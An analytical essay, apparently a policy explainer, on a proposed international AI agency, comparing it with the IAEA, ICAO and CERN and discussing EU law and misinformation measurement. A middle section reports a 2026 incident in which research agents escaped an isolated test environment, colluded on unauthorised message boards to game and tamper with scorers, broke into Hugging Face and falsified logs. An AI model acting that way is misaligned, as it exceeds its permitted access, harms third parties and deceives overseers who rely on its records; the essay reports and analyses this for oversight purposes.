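| Who can order a change? | The government, after the board calls on it to act | The national regulator or a court |
| What if the government refuses? | The board reports it to the other members and the United Nations | The government files a difference, and the agency's auditors take note |

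Under the IAEA model, inspectors could measure bias fairly well. Suppose they send the chatbot 5,000 job applications under men's names and the same 5,000 under women's, treat the two sets as separate samples, and find that it recommends about half the candidates for interview. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about two percentage points, so a gap of five points would be strong evidence of bias. To detect a one-point gap, they would need roughly four times as many applications. The result would have a margin of error, much like the IAEA's figure for unaccounted uranium.

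But the result would apply only to the applications, instructions and version of the chatbot that the inspectors used. The manager may phrase the question differently or mention that the team is all male, and the company may update the model the following week. Nobody would declare the manager's question to the agency, since the manager probably does not think of it as a regulated use of AI.

The IAEA's chain of responsibility also works poorly for AI. When a country exports nuclear material, responsibility for it passes to the recipient country. But if a manager in Brazil uses a chatbot that runs on servers in the United States, the American government can order the developer to change it, and the Brazilian government can punish the employer. Someone would have to decide which government had failed. The IAEA's final step, a report to the Security Council, makes sense for a possible bomb,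 but the Council seems unlikely to meet about a biased chatbot.

ICAO's model fits the case better because governments already regulate employers. The agency might adopt a standard that no employer may rely on a chatbot's judgment unless someone has tested the chatbot for hiring. Each country would write this into its employment law, and its labour inspectors could enforce it wherever the developer was based. The weakness is that a country could notify the agency that its law differs from the standard and leave its workers without the protection, though they would know that they lacked it.

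### Is there anything to inspect?

The Reason Foundation's commentary, which warned that the agency would threaten free speech, also argues that inspection would be impossible. It calls the comparisons with the IAEA and ICAO "spurious" because those bodies pursue finite, familiar and measurable goals, whereas generative AI changes quickly and countless people use it in unpredictable ways. These users cannot all sign an agreement, so it is unclear whom it would bind or what inspectors would examine.

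The point about signatories is weak, because neither the people who use nuclear electricity nor the companies that run the reactors have signed anything with the IAEA. Governments signed, and they make the companies comply. The IAEA does not follow nuclear material everywhere either. Under the 1972 model agreement, full safeguards do not apply to mining, and they end once the material has been used up or is too dilute to matter. Inspectors concentrate on the stages where someone could most easily divert material to a bomb.

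An AI agency could likewise concentrate on developers. Few companies train the leading models, and they keep records of their training, tests and safeguards. Inspectors could check those records, test the models and count the computing chips. This would be far less intrusive than the monitoring the commentary warns about, because nobody would need to read users' conversations.

However, overseeing developers would also leave gaps. Uranium accounting works because stolen uranium is missing from the plant. Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so inspectors could find nothing missing after a theft. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download and alter, and an inspector who approved the original model would know little about an altered copy. In the discussion after his TED talk, Marcus said that people had broken through GPT-4's safeguards within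 minutes, and that bad actors could get models without safeguards on the dark web.

Even a sound model can be misused. A developer can warn against using a chatbot to pick staff, but it may not know that a particular employer is doing so unless it monitors conversations, which would bring back the privacy problem. Authorities can oversee hiring less intrusively, because the employer is an identifiable organisation with legal duties to the people it interviews, and a labour inspector can ask how it made its decisions. An inspector can't question an anonymous fraudster. Overseeing developers is therefore the best answer to the commentary's objection, but the agency would still need national authorities to deal with the harms that users cause.

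### Powers that exist in 2026

The European Union has already built much of this for its own market. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the EU's AI Act as a set of binding rules, backed by fines, that become stricter as the risk rises. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a measurable but crude guide to danger. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive.

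Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents from developers and test their models, either itself or through independent experts. It can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In these respects the Commission is stronger than the IAEA, because it deals directly with the company and does not need its home government to co-operate. But its power depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe.

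The AI Act also covers employers, classing software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on its provider's legal duties, including managing risks and checking the data. This is the closest existing law to the policy on off-label uses that Marcus and Reuel wanted, although a court might not think that a manager who pastes one file into a system has changed its purpose.

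The rule does not yet help candidates, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a rejected candidate has to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

The United States has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

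The accord brings in outsiders, as Marcus and Reuel wanted, and covers several of the most important companies, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. When an IAEA inspector finds a breach, this triggers a procedure that the state has accepted by treaty. An auditor under the accord who finds that a chatbot marks women down can tell the company, but cannot legally make it fix the fault. The employer who uses the chatbot is not a party to the accord.

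## What would its research arm do, and why join it to oversight?

Marcus and Reuel wanted one agency to work on policy and build technical tools. Marcus had been calling for international AI research since 2017, when he proposed a laboratory modelled on CERN. That proposal had little to do with oversight, and combining research with oversight raises problems that CERN does not face.

### From machine reading to AI safety

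Marcus made the suggestion in June 2017 at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), he said that world-changing AI would almost certainly need "massive, interdisciplinary collaboration". He said CERN had thousands of researchers from over 20 countries working on problems that industry might neglect.

He developed the idea that summer in an essay for the New York Times. He wanted to teach machines to read, which he thought would take software that could parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge, and infer what the writer had left unsaid. Each of these would take a university laboratory a lifetime. Google and Facebook had enough money, but he thought the pressure of quarterly results kept them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements.

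Marcus later recalled that his 2017 proposal had focused on AI for medicine. In the essay, medicine appears only as one of the "grander projects" that might follow once machines had some understanding of the world.

By 2023 he was focused on safety, and in May he told the US Senate that the world might eventually need something like CERN for AI safety. In BBC Science Focus' *The threat of AI is real*, he wanted this laboratory to develop technologies that honour human values better than current ones do, as well as tools and metrics for auditing AI and tracking its risks. The first job would mean inventing a different kind of AI, while the Economist essay asks only for work like the second.

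### Why companies might not do the work

Marcus argues that some problems are too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for large companies. Both conditions matter because a university can solve a small problem, and a company will usually hire a large team for a profitable one.

Suppose a tool for detecting machine-made propaganda would cost $60 million to build and be worth $10 million to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. Companies have even less reason to build auditing tools, because they may lose money if outsiders can use the tools to find faults in their products. Governments can avoid these problems by sharing the cost, as CERN's members do.

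Events since 2017 have weakened the original version of this argument. Marcus wrote then that corporate research was unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs, and he cited OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, as an example of how small even the largest "open" efforts were. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marcus doesn't accept that such systems understand what they read, but companies clearly stopped neglecting machine reading once they saw money in it. The argument is stronger for safety, where much of the benefit goes to people other than the company's customers.

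Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that companies spend money on safety, but he thought they had achieved little, because nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, keep to its rules when users tried to trick it, or foresee the harm its advice might do. He thought Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, was the best idea but still inadequate. These failures show that the problems are hard, but not that a public laboratory would solve them faster.

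### How CERN works

CERN's founding convention, signed in 1953, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Its member states fund it, and each has one vote on its Council. CERN builds and runs accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. Physicists from universities around the world form teams that design detectors, install them on the ring and analyse the data.

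This arrangement suits a machine that no university could afford and that many teams can use at once. It also lets teams check each other's results. ATLAS and CMS, two teams that built different detectors on the same ring, both reported the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

Other laboratories don't need CERN's permission to run an accelerator, and it inspects nobody. French and Swiss authorities oversee radiation safety at CERN itself.

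### What would the shared machine be for AI?

The founders of the idea did not think the research arm had to be built around a very large computer. At the 2017 summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed (Kenny, 2017, *Panellists At UN*).

Whether they were right depends on the kind of research. An audit needs little computing. Sending a chatbot 10,000 job applications of 2,000 words each means processing 20 million words, which is trivial for a company that serves millions of people. Finding out why a model behaves badly can take far more, because researchers may need to train a version of the model without some of its training data and compare it with the original. Building a new kind of AI to compete with the companies' models could take even more.

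European projects have mostly used the CERN comparison for computing and investment. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) names two that have relied on it: InvestAI, the European Union's public AI investment programme, and the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched. Both may strengthen European research, but InvestAI is not an auditing laboratory, and neither project has the regulatory role that Marcus and Reuel proposed for their agency.

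Auditors lack access to models more than they lack computing power. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) complained that scientists did not know how GPT-4 worked or what data OpenAI had used to train it. A public laboratory with an enormous computer would still have this problem. He wanted companies to supply processing time for external audits, and governments to make them be open about their data and co-operate with independent investigators. Under this plan, the shared machine would partly consist of the companies' own systems, whereas CERN has never had to borrow its equipment.

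A common set of tests would be easier to share. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have started working towards one. Their international network first met in November 2024, with delegates from Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They jointly evaluated an AI model in several languages and pledged money for research on protecting people from fraud and sexual deepfakes.

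An international body is well suited to testing models in several languages. A model might refuse to help a fraudster in English but agree in Swahili, and few institutes have staff who can judge its answers in both. But the network that shared testing methods had no power to make companies use them, and China was not among the delegations.

Tests also fit badly with CERN's rule of open results. Publishing a physics experiment doesn't change how particles behave, but if the agency publishes its test questions, developers can train their models on them, and high scores will then mean very little. If it keeps the questions secret, outside scientists cannot check whether they are good. The agency could publish its methods and old questions while holding back new ones, but it would need staff to keep writing them.

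### Auditing a model that nobody can read

The essay's example of biased hiring shows why the agency would need its own researchers. An older scoring system might give a candidate two points for a degree and one for each year of experience, and an auditor could read the formula to see whether gender affected the score. A chatbot's behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a readable formula, so an auditor usually has to infer bias from its answers.

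Swapping men's and women's names on the same job applications and comparing a chatbot's verdicts detects only one kind of bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that asks for five years' experience, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women have. A chatbot that recommends exactly those 100 people passes the test, because changing a name never changes its verdict. But it recommends women at two-thirds the rate of men, below the four-fifths threshold that American regulators have traditionally used as a warning sign of discrimination.

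Whether the chatbot is unfair depends on whether the job needs five years' experience, and software can't settle that by counting. A year after the essay, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found no universally accepted framework for deciding how to implement fairness in an AI system, although the EU's AI Act expects developers to look for bias in their data. Someone has to choose a definition of fairness for an audit tool, so the people who write the rules need to work with the people who build the tool.

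### An antivirus against AI agents

Marcus and Reuel suggested "antivirus" software and experts on call in response to their example of amateurs who chain AI agents together. They did not say how the antivirus would work. Ordinary antivirus programs look for known malicious files and suspicious behaviour. An agent can do damage with ordinary commands and a stolen password, so a defender would have to detect it mostly by its behaviour.

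Events in July 2026 provide a test. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment it intended to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Greenblatt (2026) summarised outside investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, an agent judged that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board without authorisation. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to help one another cheat. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined.

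Hugging Face's systems recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The company noticed the attack because its security software uses a language model to pick out warning signs from routine activity. It fixed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, and called in outside specialists and law enforcement, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models.

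So something like an antivirus against agents already existed, and a company had built it for its own protection. Businesses have a strong reason to defend themselves, which weakens the economic case for the agency, but they have less reason to prevent their own agents from harming others. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had its own detection, but earlier detection at OpenAI would have protected it better.

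Detection at the source is also difficult because agents may falsify their records. Greenblatt reported that in over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false records of what a command did. The examples that investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents tried but failed to alter the system that generated the transcripts. But an antivirus that relied on logs agents can alter could miss the agents that most needed watching.

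Experts on call could have helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. When its staff asked commercial AI models to do this, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model that anyone can download and run privately, and did in hours what would usually take days. An agency could keep a suitable model ready for victims with less expertise, or vouch for them to the companies that provide the commercial models.

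It could also have helped to identify the attacker. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July. An agency with contacts at every leading laboratory could have asked them all to search their logs.

The agency would have been much less likely to prevent the attack. Marcus and Reuel wanted "swift and thoughtful guidance", but the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend. The essay's example would also have focused the agency on the wrong threat. Marcus and Reuel worried about amateurs with newly released tools, whereas most of the activity in July came from a model that OpenAI had not released, which experts would not have seen if they waited for public products.

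### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI chose the outside investigators for its side of the incident. OpenAI (2026) named CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as an adviser on what the agents had done in OpenAI's network and elsewhere. It also asked METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

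METR and Redwood took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This access improved the public account. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators found in the agents' reasoning that the most common purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it or tamper with it. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

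But the agreement with OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to investigating the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It also restricted them almost entirely to events between 7 and 13 July, even though OpenAI said its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May.

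Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed its servers as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed this. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event and told Hugging Face about the activity he flagged. Outside researchers also found other incidents, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only after the researchers had made them public.

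Authorities with legal powers then became involved. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. California also sued OpenAI. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, says the state accuses the company of telling investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times while disclosing only 27 of those incidents publicly. This is an allegation, and OpenAI has not lost the case. Still, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that researchers could only request.

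### Rules need tests, and testers need access

The July investigation is a good argument for joining research to oversight. METR and Redwood had the expertise to read the transcripts, but OpenAI decided which transcripts they received and which questions they could answer. An agency with both researchers and legal powers could set the scope of an investigation itself.

METR has said that researchers conducting a full investigation would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough work would also require experiments that remove parts of the training data. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth, and expects a full one could take weeks or months. Companies might agree to this voluntarily, but they have the most reason to refuse when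 the results would embarrass them.

Regulators need researchers just as much. Reuel and colleagues examined rules and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and found that many depended on tools that were underdeveloped or did not exist. For example, the EU requires companies to report very large training runs, but in 2024 nobody had a method for verifying that a company was training a large model. A company that didn't report might therefore escape notice. Developers also had to evaluate their models' risks, but no evaluation existed for many of those risks.

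Bad tests can also cause harm. Reuel and colleagues warned that poorly designed rules could burden researchers and favour large, established companies, which can afford the paperwork. They called for more research on the missing tools and more technical experts inside governing institutions. Their argument supports the Economist essay's link between rules and research, but it doesn't require a worldwide agency. The European Commission or a national regulator could hire the same experts, and METR already gives the Commission's AI Office technical support.

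International testing without legal force also has limits. At the safety institutes' first meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that governments should make tests mandatory because nothing else ensured that companies kept their safety commitments. An advisory agency like the one Marcus and Reuel sketched would not solve this problem.

### Reasons to keep them apart

An agency that both develops a test and enforces it has a reason to defend the test. Suppose it certifies 50 chatbots with its own bias audit, and a university then shows that the audit misses discrimination against older applicants. The agency would have to admit that the 50 certificates mean less than it claimed. A regulator that bought its tests from someone else could replace the supplier with less embarrassment.

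The IAEA's help with nuclear technology gives countries a reason to accept its inspectors, but an agency that wants a technology to succeed may be slow to publicise its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, partly because critics thought that promotion had weakened safety. Marcus and Reuel's agency would promote safe AI rather than AI in general, but if it built the better AI that Marcus hoped for, it would be judging its own products against those of its competitors.

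Companies could also gain influence through the research. Marcus worried in 2023 about regulatory capture, in which governments write rules that suit the dominant firms, and he wanted independent scientists involved. But an agency that depended on those firms for models and processing time might hesitate to criticise them. Legal rights of access would reduce this risk, because the agency could keep working without staying on good terms with the companies.

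Research and inspection also have different rules about secrecy. CERN publishes its results, whereas a company will resist giving inspectors its model weights without a promise of secrecy. If the same scientists did both jobs, they would constantly have to decide what they could publish. A separate laboratory that handled no company secrets could be much more open, though it would learn less about the most advanced models.

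Marcus did not always insist on a single organisation. His list in BBC Science Focus includes a global agency for AI and a CERN-like laboratory as separate items. In June 2023 he welcomed a call by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, for both a CERN for AI and something like an IAEA.

It would probably be better to separate measuring AI from building it. The people who design audits should work alongside the people who write and enforce the rules, since each group needs what the other knows. Inventing more trustworthy AI takes different staff and far more computing, and that work could be done elsewhere without weakening the audits. The agency could guard against becoming attached to its own tests by paying outside teams to check them, much as the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN checked each other's work.

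Accident investigation may need a third body, separate from both research and oversight. In aviation, from which Marcus and Reuel took their softer model, ICAO's standards call for accident investigators who are independent of the national aviation authority, because the authority's mistakes may have contributed to a crash. If an AI agency had approved OpenAI's test environment before July 2026, investigators would have had to examine why it did so.

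## Can anyone measure misinformation and AI's share of it?

Marcus and Reuel described counting misinformation more precisely than any other research task. They asked how much there is, how fast it is growing and how much AI contributes, and researchers in Europe have since tried to answer all three questions. Their numbers are useful, but each depends on what the researchers counted as false and which posts they looked at.

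### What counts, and out of what

Marcus and Reuel did not define misinformation. Some posts are plainly false, such as a claim that essential oils cure cancer. Others are accurate but misleading, like a post saying that a man died a week after his vaccination, which leaves readers to conclude that the vaccine killed him. Many more are opinions that nobody can verify.

The European Union counts a falsehood as disinformation only if someone spread it for money or to deceive people. Fact-checkers can rarely tell the motive from a single post. The largest European study, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by the Paris-based fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, therefore covers false or misleading claims that may cause public harm, whatever the author's intent.

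Researchers must also choose between counting posts and counting views. If 20 of 1,000 posts are false, and each false post gets 10,000 views while each true one gets 1,000, then false posts make up 2% of the posts but get 17% of the views. Counting views better reflects what people see.

The measured share of false posts also depends on which posts the total includes. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. One divides the false posts by all posts. The other divides them only by posts that are false, credible or unverifiable, which leaves out entertainment and other irrelevant material. If a sample of 1,000 posts contains 50 false ones and 500 about football, the first method gives 5% and the second gives 10%. Amarasinghe and colleagues prefer the second because it compares false posts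 with legitimate posts on similar subjects.

False posts' share of views can grow even as the number of views they get falls. The posts that Science Feedback collected in spring 2025 had about 24 billion views, and those it collected that October had about 18 billion. If false posts' share of views had risen from 10% to 12% in that time, their views would still have fallen from 2.4 billion to about 2.2 billion.

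### Why a good detector can give a bad total

Suppose 2% of posts are false, and a program catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 100,000 posts, 2,000 are false, and the program flags 1,600 of them. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 true posts. In total it flags 6,500 posts, or 6.5%, more than three times the real share of false posts. Only about a quarter of the flagged posts are false.

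Anyone who knows the program's error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true share of false posts, and q the share that the program flags. The program's sensitivity, se, is the share of false posts that it flags, here 0.80. Its specificity, sp, is the share of true posts that it leaves alone, here 0.95. The flagged posts consist of the false ones that the program catches and the true ones that it flags by mistake:

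q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

With the numbers above, p is 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, which is right. But the researchers would have to know the specificity very accurately. If they assume 94% instead of 95%, the formula gives 0.005 / 0.74, or about 0.7%, so an error of one percentage point cuts the estimate by about two-thirds. If they assume 93%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible.

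People would have to check the program's verdicts on about 1,800 true posts to know its specificity to within one percentage point, and about 180,000 to know it to within a tenth of a point. They would also have to repeat the check as subjects and languages changed. Suppose the actual share of misinformation stays at 2%, but a new subject in the news causes the program to flag 6% of true posts instead of 5%. Researchers who still assume 5% will report that misinformation has risen to 3.3%.

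This matters much less where misinformation is common. If 20% of posts were false, the same one-point error would change the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

People can also read a random sample of posts instead of using a detector. If they read 500 posts and find 10 false ones, the true share is probably between about 1% and 3.6%. That range is wide, and people make mistakes too, but the result doesn't depend on the detector's specificity. The European researchers mostly used this method.

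### The European measurements

In a 2023 pilot study of disinformation indicators for the EU, the company TrustLab searched platforms for keywords related to disinformation and counted how many results were false. Science Feedback calls this "discoverability". It is useful to know what people find when they search for "climate scam", but most people come across misinformation while looking at something else. Science Feedback thought TrustLab had collected too little data to measure how much misinformation ordinary users see.

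Science Feedback and its partners did this on a larger scale in March–April and October 2025, covering Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Their main funder was a European media fund, which fits Marcus and Reuel's suggestion that companies might not be interested enough in such work.

The researchers asked each platform for a random sample of posts, citing an EU law that gives researchers access to public data. Only LinkedIn provided one. X refused, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements. For the other platforms, the researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "remigration".

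In October the search produced 3.3 million posts. A language model removed irrelevant posts from a random selection of these. The team then drew 600 posts for each platform in each country, up to 14,400 in all. They weighted the draw by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to appear as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged every post drawn, and a second fact-checker independently judged a fifth of them, giving the same label 85% of the time. Marcus and Reuel suggested a similar method, in which a program would sort the posts and people would judge them.

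The table gives the estimated share of false or misleading posts, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. The spring figures come from the reanalysis by Amarasinghe and colleagues, and the October figures from Science Feedback.

| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 | Share of October's false posts with AI images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
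| Facebook | 14.0% (12.0–16.0) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.6% (6.2–9.0) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.7% (0.9–2.6) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% |

These figures cover only widely seen posts on five subjects, so they do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. Science Feedback chose the subjects because they attract misinformation, and half the keywords tend to turn it up. Weighting the sample by views reduces this bias but does not remove it.

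The result also varies with the country and the definition. In October the false share on TikTok was about 39% in France and about 17% in Spain. Adding "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without necessarily making a false claim, raised TikTok's overall figure from 25% to 40.5%.

### Did misinformation grow during 2025?

Science Feedback reported notable increases on TikTok and YouTube and little change on Facebook, Instagram and X. But its ranges for October account only for sample size and disagreement among fact-checkers. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the choice of keywords was a much larger source of uncertainty in the spring data.

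They tested this by drawing hundreds of new keyword lists at random from the original, with some words repeated and others left out, and recalculating the result for each list. For posts in Slovak, the range widened from 6.5–8.8% to 4.5–16.7%. They could do this only for TikTok, X and YouTube, because they lacked the matching keywords for the other platforms. The narrow ranges for Facebook and Instagram in the table are therefore partly due to missing data.

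They also corrected for mistakes by the junior fact-checkers, much as the formula above does for a program. They worked out how often a senior colleague's review changed a junior's label, then applied those rates to the posts that no senior had reviewed. This raised the estimate for French posts from 17.5% to 19.7%. Corrections like this may partly explain why published figures for the same data differ. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives about 11% for X in spring, while the reanalysis gives 9.3%.

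With the wider ranges, the rise on TikTok could easily be a chance result of which keywords the researchers searched for. The evidence for a rise on YouTube is stronger, because the two ranges barely overlap. But the researchers got official access to YouTube's data only in time for the October round, so they collected part of that data in a new way. They also used official access to TikTok's data in October. A change in method is therefore most likely to have affected the results for the two platforms with the biggest increases. If both rounds used much the same keywords, some of the error would cancel out in the comparison, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

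### How much of it do people make with AI?

In October 2025 the fact-checkers also recorded whether each false or misleading post contained AI-made images or video. On TikTok 24% did, and on YouTube 19% did. Since a quarter of the TikTok posts counted in the estimate were false or misleading, about 6% of all the TikTok posts counted were false or misleading and contained AI-made images or video.

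The true proportions are probably higher. The fact-checkers looked for AI images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text, which is much harder to spot. Many posts on X are plain text, so the 4.4% figure there is best read as a minimum. Good synthetic video could also have fooled the fact-checkers, although they may sometimes have mistaken real footage for fake.

Only 16.5% of the AI-made false posts carried a visible label. Science Feedback breaks this down into 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These must be shares of the AI-made posts across all platforms, because they add up to roughly the total. They are therefore a poor measure of how often each company labels its own content.

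Science Feedback inferred rapid growth from these figures, but it had not measured AI content in the spring, so it has only one measurement. The best evidence of growth is older and comes from *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), which covers 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. The team, mostly from Google, employed 83 people to classify the pictures and videos behind the false claims.

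AI-generated images were very rare in the collection until early 2023, but within months they were almost as common among doctored images as ordinary photo edits. Most misleading images in the collection were undoctored, though. They were usually real photographs with a false description, such as a picture of a resort in Singapore presented as a hotel in Kenya. Detecting AI is therefore an unreliable way to find misinformation, because a detector would miss these photographs and flag a harmless AI-generated cartoon.

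Collections of fact checks also cannot show how much misinformation exists, because fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose 10 of 1,000 false images come from AI. If fact-checkers have time for 100 images and check all 10 AI images because they are new and interesting, AI's share will look like 10% when it is really 1%.

Dufour and colleagues looked for this effect by counting how many fact checks each image received. The number of fact checks per AI image jumped in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and soon fell back to about the level for other edited images. They concluded that the rise in AI images probably reflected both real growth and a shift in attention. They removed duplicate images from their counts but could not correct for fact-checkers choosing AI images over other false ones.

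### Why a share of posts is not a share of harm

The damage AI does through misinformation depends on how many people see an AI-made post, believe it and act on it, and on whether they would have come across the same claim anyway. Even a perfect count of AI-made posts would not measure that damage.

AI's share of misinformation posts doesn't measure harm, because each post counts once regardless of how much damage it could do. One AI video in the October sample features "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an invented doctor in a white coat who claims that honey raises testosterone. It had 61,700 views and no AI label. Someone who believes it may eat too much honey, while someone who believes a typed message that essential oils cure cancer may refuse treatment. A higher AI share could mean only that people had made more videos with low-risk claims like the one about honey.

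Counting views helps a little. The AI-made false posts in the sample had about 34 million of the roughly 1.9 billion views for all sampled posts, or less than 2%. Counting reactions is more doubtful. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted false claims received about ten times as many likes, shares and comments per post as credible accounts, relative to their followers, but only about five times as many views. Some of the commenters may have been objecting to the posts.

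Counts of images also miss other ways AI contributes, such as when a propagandist uses a chatbot to translate a false article into 20 languages. But they include posts for which AI made no difference because the author would otherwise have used a stock photograph. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that it is extremely hard to make good policy without measuring the technology's material impact. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, and AI's share of posts doesn't provide that comparison.

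### The 2024 American election

Marcus and Reuel reported that experts feared a flood of AI misinformation before the 2024 presidential election and a general distrust that would harm democracy.

In the best-known AI fake of the campaign, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But as far as anyone has been able to count, the expected flood of AI fakes did not arrive. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections, including the American one. The same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published an analysis of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by Wired journalists.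 They found that half were not deceptive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Meta was reporting on its own platforms, and its figure leaves out any AI content its fact-checkers missed or never saw. The 78 cases show how people used AI, but not how often. Neither source measured whether anyone changed their vote. Still, enough AI misinformation to threaten the election should have been visible in both.

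The fear of general distrust is harder to test. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. He could make the claim because people knew that AI could produce such a picture, but a count of AI-generated posts would not include his claim. The 2024 elections also don't settle what will happen in later ones. A year later, Science Feedback found AI images or video in 7% of the false posts it sampled on Facebook. Its method and countries differ too much from Meta's for a direct comparison, but the later figure is not reassuring.

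### Would the agency decide what is true?

The Reason Foundation made the most serious objection to this part of the proposal. It accepted that governments, not the agency, would punish people for misinformation, but worried that the agency would make this easier. A president or king who wanted to silence a critic could say that independent international experts, not he, had judged the critic's statement false. The foundation also asked who would represent "society at large" in the agency and who would choose those representatives. It compared the plan to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration announced in 2022 and soon abandoned, and predicted that experts with power would eventually abuse it.

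Experts can also be wrong in good faith. In early 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed people had made the virus that causes covid-19. It stopped that May, after the American government ordered a new inquiry into whether the virus came from a laboratory. If a worldwide agency had put that claim on a list of falsehoods, it would have had to either defend the list or admit that governments had punished people for asking a reasonable question.

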